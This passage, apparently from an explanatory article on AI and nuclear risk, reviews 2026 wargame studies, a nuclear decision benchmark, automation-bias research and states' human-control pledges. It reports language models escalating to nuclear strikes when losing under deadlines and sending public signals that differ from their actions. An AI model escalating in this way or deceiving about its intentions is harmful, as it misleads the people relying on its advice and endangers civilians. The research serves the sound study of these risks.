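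AI makes convincing fakes easier to make. In one of the article's fictional scenarios, a third party floods social media with false satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move. The country's rival cannot check the images in time and attacks first. In another, hackers plant a fake video in a country's intelligence system, which uses AI to help collect and analyse material. The video shows a rival's generals planning a strike. Both are examples of catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes a conflict between two others. False information can also cause inadvertent escalation, in which nobody intended to start a war.

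However, nuclear powers can check a fake against evidence from satellites, radar, spies and direct contacts with their rivals. A fake video of a missile launch, for example, would not make a missile appear on radar. The 2016 story fooled a minister into posting a threat, a much less serious step than moving nuclear forces. Fakes are more dangerous when they confirm what leaders already fear and when there is little time to check. They could also turn the public against compromise even if officials know the truth.

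### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

AI can help an attacker find weaknesses in the software that nuclear forces use. The attacker might corrupt warning data, block communications or try to send a false order. Disconnecting a system from the internet does not fully protect it. The Modern War Institute article warns that an attacker could introduce malicious software into a missile submarine during construction or when it returns to port for repairs and updates.

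The victim of a cyberattack on command systems may not know who attacked or why. Many of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an intrusion meant to gather intelligence about conventional weapons can look like preparation for a nuclear strike and lead to inadvertent escalation. A third party could also imitate one of two rivals to provoke a war between them, which is known as catalytic war. And a state that believed it could disable its enemy's nuclear command might be tempted to start a war intentionally by striking first.

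This route is hard to judge because AI also helps defenders. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) lists cybersecurity for nuclear command among the areas where the US military is already making progress with AI. Maas and colleagues consider it unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Most terrorist groups probably could not carry out a sophisticated attack on these systems, although AI may make it easier. Even so, this route deserves more concern than automated launch, because it does not require a nuclear power to give up control of its own weapons.

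### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks. AI could combine data from drones, satellites and underwater sensors to find these missiles. A state that expected to destroy all of its rival's weapons might intentionally escalate by striking first. The rival might fear this and fire early, or disperse its forces in a way that looked like preparation for war.

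After finding a mobile missile launcher, an attacker must send its location to a weapon that can reach it before it moves, and must do this for almost every launcher at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, five launchers will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. Even with a 99% success rate per launcher, there is a 63% chance that at least one will survive.

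Submarines are even harder to track. Horowitz argues that small underwater drones have limited power and that radio and sound carry data poorly through the sea. Tracking submarines would require a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

These obstacles make a successful first strike unlikely, but the danger remains because a government may overestimate its rival's technology. Maas and colleagues point out that drones sent only to monitor nuclear forces could look like scouts for an attack. Racing to deploy unsafe AI would also make the other routes more dangerous.

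### Why safeguards can add risk

Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, even when everyone tries to prevent them. A system is vulnerable when its parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict and it is tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads directly to the next with little time to intervene. Perrow's term "normal" means that accidents follow from the system's design, not that they are frequent.

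Software can create both features. Horowitz and colleagues describe how a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007.

A new safeguard can increase risk because it adds parts that may fail or interact unexpectedly. It can also make operators less careful. Suppose officers accept 10% of false alarms as real, and engineers add an AI filter that removes 80% of false alarms before the officers see them. If the officers stay equally alert, only 2% of false alarms now get through. But if they come to trust the filter and accept 60% of the false alarms it passes, 12% get through, more than the 10% without the filter.

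There is good evidence that people relax in this way. In flight-simulation experiments, participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse at a monitoring task than participants without one. Those with the aid missed problems that it did not flag and followed its advice even when other reliable instruments contradicted it. During the Iraq War in 2003, Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that "trusting the system without question" was part of the Patriot community's culture.

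Some new safeguards can help even if the theory is right. Automation, for example, has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. In the example above, the filter cuts the danger by four-fifths if the officers stay alert, so whether it helps depends on training and realistic tests. Experts also disagree about how far the theory applies to nuclear forces. Horowitz observes that people who think luck has prevented accidental nuclear war will see any added complexity as a serious risk, while those who credit skill and planning will consider it more manageable.

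### How AI could reduce the danger

Faster and more accurate warning is the largest potential benefit of AI. If AI recognised a launch a few minutes earlier, or helped to resolve conflicting signals, leaders would have more time to seek confirmation and call their rivals. People also make errors when they are tired, angry or badly trained, and software could catch some of those errors.

Other uses carry less risk because a mistake would rarely affect a launch decision. Lin suggests that AI could predict which missile parts need replacing. It could also continuously review personnel records and alert supervisors to people who may no longer be fit to handle nuclear weapons, or help verify the identity of anyone who seeks access to them. These measures would strengthen human control.

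AI might make some arsenals more stable. A country with few nuclear weapons could put them on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months, which would make them harder to destroy in a first strike. Its leaders would then have less reason to fire early in a crisis. But no crew would be on board to deal with a malfunction.

Horowitz expects the balance of risks and benefits to change over time. People often trust a new technology too much. After some failures, they may trust it too little and forgo benefits such as earlier warning. With experience, their trust comes closer to matching how reliable the technology is. On this view, the danger is greatest if armed forces adopt AI for nuclear warning while people still trust it too much. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is making nuclear operations a lower priority for AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work,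 which may give it time to gain experience in those areas first. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence from real use to establish whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk.

### The role of human choices

An article in AI Frontiers argues that politics will decide whether nuclear war occurs. It says leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not hand the most important decision of their lives to an AI. Armed forces also have little need for AI in planning nuclear strikes, since most of the targets are large and chosen in advance. The article therefore describes the fear of an AI launching nuclear weapons as a distraction, along with the attention given to experiments in which language models choose nuclear war.

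This is a strong argument against the automated-launch route, but the same article warns that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misjudgement and faster weapons. Countries cannot measure the quality of a rival's AI as easily as they can count its warheads, so they may overestimate the threat, as Americans did in the 1950s when they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

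Governments may also misjudge whether AI favours attack or defence. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave attackers a decisive advantage, and this encouraged them to go to war quickly. In practice, both helped defenders. A government that makes the same mistake about AI could start a war even if its software works correctly.

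## What do experiments show about AI advice in a nuclear crisis?

Commanders already use language models to help choose targets. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but staff could still ask the same models for advice in a nuclear crisis. The danger depends on what the models recommend and how readily people follow them, which researchers have mostly studied separately.

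Two studies from 2024 shaped the early debate. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

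One 2026 study let newer models play long games in which they could build a reputation and deceive each other. Another from the same year used real countries and asked each question several times.

### Crisis games between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead fictional nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

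On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose an action and a public signal announcing its intentions. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint and still attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Each later saw the other's signal and action, and could use that record to decide whether to believe the next signal.

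The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each action but not the number Payne gave it, which was 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 for a threat to destroy major cities, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

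Payne added random accidents to represent miscommunication, technical failure and unauthorised action. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear end of the scale, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, according to Payne.

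| Model | Level 450 or above | Level 850 or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached level 450, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. This is best read as an upper limit on nuclear use, because two of the actions above 450 are threats, and a model could reach 850 by threatening cities without firing a weapon. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95% figure for threats of nuclear strikes.

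All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. In one of these cases, it had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned them into an attack on cities. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, bases its title on this two-to-one ratio and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. The ratio depends heavily on the accident rate Payne chose. At 10% per action, a model that takes ten nuclear-level actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Payne used accidents to see how models handle misunderstandings, so their frequency in the game doesn't measure how often real ones happen.

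### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. In 11 of these games, one side won by building a large enough lead, often well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached level 450 or above in every game and won six out of eight.

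In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had often misjudged it by predicting that its earlier restraint would continue.

These results do not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. According to one prompt, success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A better test would be to give models the same crisis with and without a deadline.

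The scoring also rewarded escalation. A side that conceded while its opponent escalated would lose territory, which makes it less alarming that the models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 7% of choices. One side could also win by attacking the other's cities, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

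The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used on the fourth turn. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. Payne could not test this explanation because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

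### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested many more situations in a simpler format. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest were about arms control, stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The team varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

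In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The "nuclear-option rate", the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike, ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, made by Zhipu AI. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended a nuclear strike in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended one.

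This doesn't necessarily contradict Payne's results, because Jensen and colleagues count individual answers, while Payne's 95% is the share of whole games. The two sides in Payne's study together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include at least one strike.

The same model can also look very safe or very dangerous depending on the situation researchers put it in. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended a nuclear strike in less than 0.01% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but reached level 450 or above in all of Payne's games with deadlines.

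### Countries, wording and chance

The nuclear-option rate varied widely by country. Averaged across the models, it was 31% when North Korea was the decision-maker, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because nuclear powers have different policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias. But the differences do show that tests with invented countries, such as Payne's, leave out the country's identity, which strongly affects the advice.

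Wording had a smaller effect. In one version, the team added two sentences, one saying that the situation threatened the country's survival and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The nuclear-option rate rose from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 25% for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. The team always added both sentences together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

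All the prompts were in English. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. A test in one language may therefore be a poor guide to the advice an officer in another country would receive.

Models often changed their answers even when the question stayed the same. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There are several likely reasons:

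- **Random variation:** language models choose their words partly at random, and the team used a setting that preserved this. Five matching answers is also a strict test. A model that favours one option 80% of the time will give that answer five times in a row only about a third of the time.
- **The number of options:** the escalation prompts offered five options and had no agreed correct answer. In arms control, where there were only two options, all five answers matched for 65% of prompts.
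- **The order of options:** the team shuffled the options each time. This probably had a small effect, because the models chose each position on the list between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

Some of the disagreements were minor, such as switching between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24% of the escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second answer might differ this much.

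A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear strikes most often. A model that shows restraint in a crisis may not show it in other nuclear decisions. Claude was among the models that chose nuclear options least often, but it rejected arms-control agreements in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models.

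AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact percentages may not apply to the newer ones. Greater ability does not by itself show whether a model will recommend more or less restraint. The finding that advice varied with deadlines, countries and chance is more useful, because it shows what testers need to check in any new model.

### How people respond to AI advice

A model's recommendation matters only if it affects what people do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change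 their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as well tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants had enough information to check it, members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, which is a direct measure of automation bias. Across all kinds of advice, the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, but whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. That is encouraging, because a source's testing record is a better reason to trust it than whether it is a machine.

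Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they cannot establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers.

Other research also suggests that expertise helps. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four studies without it, experts were doing tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in the result.

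Nuclear advisers are experts with a great deal at stake, which should make them more careful. But they have no experience of fighting a nuclear war, and they must predict what a rival will do. According to the survey, difficult predictions can increase automation bias. Participants in the aircraft test could compare the picture with a guide, but officials have no comparable guide for judging whether a rival will back down.

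People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Telling officers to be suspicious of AI would therefore not be enough, because they also need to know when to trust it.

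### Do these results apply to real crises?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), by two specialists in wargaming, argues that we can learn about language models from games between them, but very little about how humans would fight a nuclear war. Military wargames exist to study human judgement, including how people argue, which intelligence they ignore and how they explain their choices afterwards. That judgement is missing when software replaces the players.

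Payne partly agrees, and presents much of the research as a study of how AI models reason. But Payne also hopes that simulations will help researchers explore real crises, once they have checked where models reason like people. Neither of the 2026 studies provides that check, because neither had human experts answer the same questions. Panda and Reddie's objection is therefore strong against using these games to predict what governments will do, but much weaker against using them to learn what advice a model might give.

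Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of the published writing they learn from. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and officials tend to express their doubts in private.

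If this explanation is right, it is a reason to worry about AI advice, because training on the same one-sided literature would also affect a model's advice in a real crisis. But it cannot fully explain the results, because the models were probably trained on much of the same literature, yet GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE.

A related criticism is that Payne's Cold War setting encouraged the models to act out a familiar story. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive behaviour whichever country it played, and that the models behaved very differently from each other in the same setting. This shows that the setting did not determine the result, but it could still have made every model somewhat more aggressive.

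Nothing real was at stake in either study. This matters a lot for human players, because fear can restrain people in a real crisis, as it did Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. It may matter less for a language model's answers, since the model would not lose a home or family in a nuclear war. However, a model might respond differently to an obviously fictional game than to real intelligence reports.

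Another limitation is that the models had to choose from fixed options, while real advisers can suggest a private message, a conditional offer or a delay to gather more information. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. When they did, they usually proposed combining listed options or attaching conditions to one. Reviewers matched 28 of the 40 proposed alternatives to the answer the model had usually given before. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The fixed options therefore excluded some useful advice but probably did not cause most of the aggression.

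### Commanding and advising

In Payne's simulations, the models commanded their countries, whereas a real model would probably advise leaders. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would defer to such advice, noting that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Payne accepts, in an interview for Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but says that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

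AI advice can make nuclear threats more common even if leaders seldom follow it. Suppose a leader would make a nuclear threat in 5% of crises without AI, and a model recommends one in 20%. If the leader follows the model's advice in one crisis out of ten and ignores it in the rest, the leader will make a threat in 6.5% of crises. This is far below the 20% that would result if the leader always followed the advice, but almost a third more than without AI.

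If the figures were reversed, with the leader at 20% and the model at 5%, the advice would reduce the number of threats. Without comparable results for human advisers, we cannot tell from Jensen and colleagues' figures which case is more realistic. A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything, for example by leaving an option off a list or describing an uncertain report as a fact, but neither study measured this.

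Some leaders might also want automation because it could make their nuclear threats more believable. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation may have this effect because it gives humans less control over whether to carry out a threat. A government could therefore see a benefit in giving up control even if it did not think the machine had better judgement. Improving the machine's advice would not remove this danger.

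### What a useful test would measure

Before an armed force uses a model for advice in a crisis, it should measure how the model changes people's decisions. Testers could give two groups of officers the same simulated crisis and let only one group use the AI. The AI's advice should include some incorrect recommendations, and testers should record how often officers accept bad advice, reject good advice and check other sources. The group without AI would also show how people decide on their own, a comparison that the 2026 studies lack.

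The officers should use the system with the documents, instructions and software it would have in service, because these can change a model's behaviour. Testers should not limit the courses of action it can suggest, and they should record whether its answers include concessions, requests for more information or proposals to contact the rival. They should also check whether its summaries leave out important evidence or hide uncertainty.

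Testers should then run each crisis many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the deadline, the country, the wording or the language. They should report both the average answer and how much the answers vary. If a small change in wording turns a call for talks into a nuclear threat, officers need to know that before they rely on the system.

Dangerous recommendations may be rare, so a short test could easily miss them. If a system makes no dangerous recommendation in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This applies only to crises like those in the test, and asking about one crisis 3,000 times would not make the trials independent. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear strike in nearly 30,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, but those answers did little to predict how it would behave when it was losing a game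 with a deadline. Testers therefore need to include a wide range of crises, including ones in which the country the model is advising is about to lose, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

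## Is it enough that humans decide on nuclear use?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state that keeps this promise cannot let software launch a nuclear strike on its own, but it can still let software judge whether an attack is under way, choose targets and draft the options its leader sees.

### The commitments in order

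- **2022:** In a review of its nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons, whatever use it made of AI. France joined both countries in a similar statement.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
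- **December 2024:** The US Congress added a statement of policy to its annual defence law. It says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass it.
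- **December 2025:** By 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. In UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Such resolutions do not legally bind states.
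- **November 2026:** President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- **December 2026:** The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

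### How the promises differ

Jensen and colleagues list the seven states as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. They write that these states have made the commitment "in some form", so the seven may not all have promised the same thing.

The two exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a rule about who controls them. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike.

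The 2024 US–China wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French wording also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision, which could include early warning and intelligence. The General Assembly went further and demanded human control of the whole command system.

That breadth may explain why Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution in committee even though they had all promised human control. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi also voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) adds that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States also objected more generally to international rules. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*,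 Klare (2025) reports that it rejected a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", and Klare regards its nuclear vote as part of the same outlook.

The Trump–Xi understanding extends well beyond nuclear weapons to all major military operations, though Bessent did not explain which operations count as major. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who presses a button on the software's recommendation is still involved in the decision. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes no agreement on military decisions, only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control.

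On the same day, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention AI, but the talks would give the three governments a chance to agree on clearer wording.

### What human control leaves open

Even the narrowest of the nuclear promises excludes a system that detects an attack and fires without a person's approval. A state could keep that promise and still use AI in four earlier steps:

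- **Warning:** software decides whether a burst of heat is a missile launch.
- **Assessment:** software estimates who fired, what the missiles will hit and how many of the country's own weapons will survive.
- **Target lists:** software chooses what to strike in return and matches each target to a weapon.
- **Options:** software drafts the short list of responses that reaches the leader, with a forecast of what each would achieve.

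Armed forces are already moving in this direction. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the commander in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and argues that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the final decision.

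A person has formal control if they hold the authority to decide and they give the order. Effective control also requires enough accurate information, time and alternatives that the person could realistically decide differently. The commitments secure formal control much more clearly than effective control.

### Perimeter, a system with a small human crew

The Soviet Union built a system that shows how hard it is to draw this line. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. In the West it became known as the "Dead Hand". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later described how it operated:

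1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shock waves.
3. If the sensors found them, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, it waited.
4. If the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to launch, special rockets flew across the country and transmitted orders to the nuclear missiles.

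Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter with no crew but rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

Perimeter arguably satisfies a promise that humans decide on nuclear use. Leaders had to activate it, and officers had to send the final order. But the officers would have known little about events outside beyond what the system showed them. If a fault had cut their links to Moscow while the sensors gave a false reading, they would have had the authority to refuse but no good way to discover the mistake. The main safeguard against a mistaken launch would have been their own doubt, which their training and orders might have discouraged.

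The wording of the promise therefore matters. A rule requiring human involvement would allow Perimeter, but one requiring human control over "informing" the decision might also require people to confirm the explosions. Replacing the crew with software would break either rule.

Perimeter may also have made nuclear war less likely in one way. Yarynich argued that it allowed Soviet leaders to wait when a warning was uncertain, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. Without it, they might have felt pressure to fire at once. A complete ban on automating retaliation could therefore make some leaders act more hastily, unless they had another way to ensure their forces would survive.

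### A crisis, minute by minute

A leader could have formal control of a decision that software had largely settled, as in this invented example. A country is fighting a conventional war with a nuclear-armed rival whose missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. The country's leader must order a launch by minute 20 to use its land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

- **Minute 0:** Satellites detect heat near the rival's missile fields. The warning software considers two explanations, a missile launch and fires from recent air strikes. It reports a launch with 95% confidence and leaves the fires out of its report.
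- **Minute 3:** A second command centre also reports a launch. Officers take this as confirmation, but both centres use the same software and satellite data.
- **Minute 6:** Planning software predicts that the attack will destroy 80% of the country's land-based missiles. It ranks responses by how many of the country's weapons would be used before they are lost. Three nuclear strikes come top, and waiting comes sixth. The leader's briefing has room for three options.
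- **Minute 10:** Advisers brief the leader, who now has ten minutes.
- **Minute 13:** The leader asks how certain the attack is. An adviser reads out the figure of 95%.
- **Minute 15:** Radar should be able to see the missiles by now, but it shows nothing. The software attributes this to jamming and doesn't alert anyone.
- **Minute 17:** The leader chooses the smallest of the three strikes.
- **Minute 19:** Missile crews check the codes and fire.

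The leader had full authority and could have refused. Crews confirmed that the order was valid and carried it out. This formally meets even the strict American standard, provided that officers reviewed the software's reports. But the leader never learned about the fires or the empty radar screen, and the list of options did not include waiting. Knowing any of these things might have changed the decision.

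The figure of 95% was also misleading. It measured how closely the signal resembled a launch, but the leader needed to know the probability that an attack had begun. If false alarms of this kind are ten times as common as real attacks, only one alarm in eleven, or about 9%, will be genuine, even if the software recognises every real attack.

Time pressure made the problem worse. The leader in this example took 17 minutes to order a strike, while Petrov needed 23 minutes to be sure that the Soviet alarm of 1983 was false.

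Human staff can also discard explanations, leave options off lists and present guesses as facts. A well-designed program might do better, for example by drawing attention to the empty radar screen. The danger is that one program could replace several separate human judgements. Kimball quotes a 2021 US commission on AI, which described how data then passed from a sensor to a weapon through a series of people, and expected AI to automate some of the steps in between. Petrov worked at one of those steps. If the same software handles several of them, a single error can pass through them all, and automation bias makes the remaining people less likely to notice it.

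### Would stronger rules work?

There are two objections to the basic rule that humans must decide on nuclear use. Other states cannot verify that a government is following it, because the government could hide an automated launch system in secret software. The rule may also be unnecessary, since most leaders do not want to give up the decision.

The second objection is largely right about the present, but a state that came to doubt its ability to retaliate might still decide to automate launch. A promise made in calm conditions gives officers and officials a reason to resist such a plan later. A government that already wants to keep control gives up little by making the promise and has no reason to cheat, but for the same reasons the promise does not reduce the danger very much. Stronger rules would have to deal with the information, options and time that a leader has when deciding.

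#### Independent warning

A government could require two sources with separate sensors and software to indicate an attack before anyone recommends a launch. The United States already seeks confirmation from both satellites and radar, which detect missiles in different ways. That protection weakens if one AI system interprets the data from both.

Suppose each of the two sources gives a false alarm in one crisis out of 100. If the errors are independent, both sources will be wrong together in one crisis out of 10,000. If a fault in shared software causes all the errors, both will be wrong in one crisis out of 100, so the second source adds no protection.

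Rivals could not easily check whether a state followed this rule. The state would still benefit from following it, even if its rivals did not, because it would be less likely to act on a false alarm. The rule is also useful even though states have no plans to automate launch, because it covers warning systems, where AI is much more attractive to them. The main drawback is that if one source fails during a real attack, leaders may lose time they need to respond.

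#### Limits on named functions

A more detailed rule could forbid AI from issuing or authenticating launch orders, hiding disagreements between sensors, or removing options from a leader's briefing. It could still allow AI to predict when equipment needs repair or compare satellite and radar data for signs of a false alarm.

Human control is hard to verify because two programs with very different functions can look identical from outside, and an engineer can change either one with an update. In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice, without prejudice to national security. Publication would help a little, since a state's own legislators, inspectors and officers might be able to confirm that it followed its policy, even though foreign governments could not.

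The argument that nobody plans to automate launch is a strong objection to the ban on AI issuing orders. It is not an objection to the limits on using AI in sensor reports and briefings, because a government could break those limits while its leader kept full authority to launch.

#### Minimum time to decide

A government could promise not to launch nuclear weapons on warning alone, or require a waiting period before any launch. In the example above, a 30-minute wait would have prevented the war, because no missiles would have arrived.

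A waiting period is the most direct way to give leaders more time, but also the most dangerous if the attack is real. The country could lose most of its land-based missiles, and perhaps its leader, before it could respond. A state with missile submarines at sea could accept that loss because it could still retaliate, though it would need a plan for who takes command if the leader dies. A state without secure forces might reject the rule or build its own version of Perimeter. Governments would therefore need to combine a waiting period with forces and command centres that can survive an attack.

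A rival cannot verify a promise to wait, and a leader could break it in a crisis. Physical steps are more credible. For example, a state that stores its warheads away from its missiles cannot launch within minutes, and other countries may be able to observe some of the preparations for a launch. A waiting period would help even if a country used no AI, so the objection about automated launch misses the point. Much of the pressure in the example came from the country's policy of launching before its missiles could be destroyed.

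#### A binding agreement

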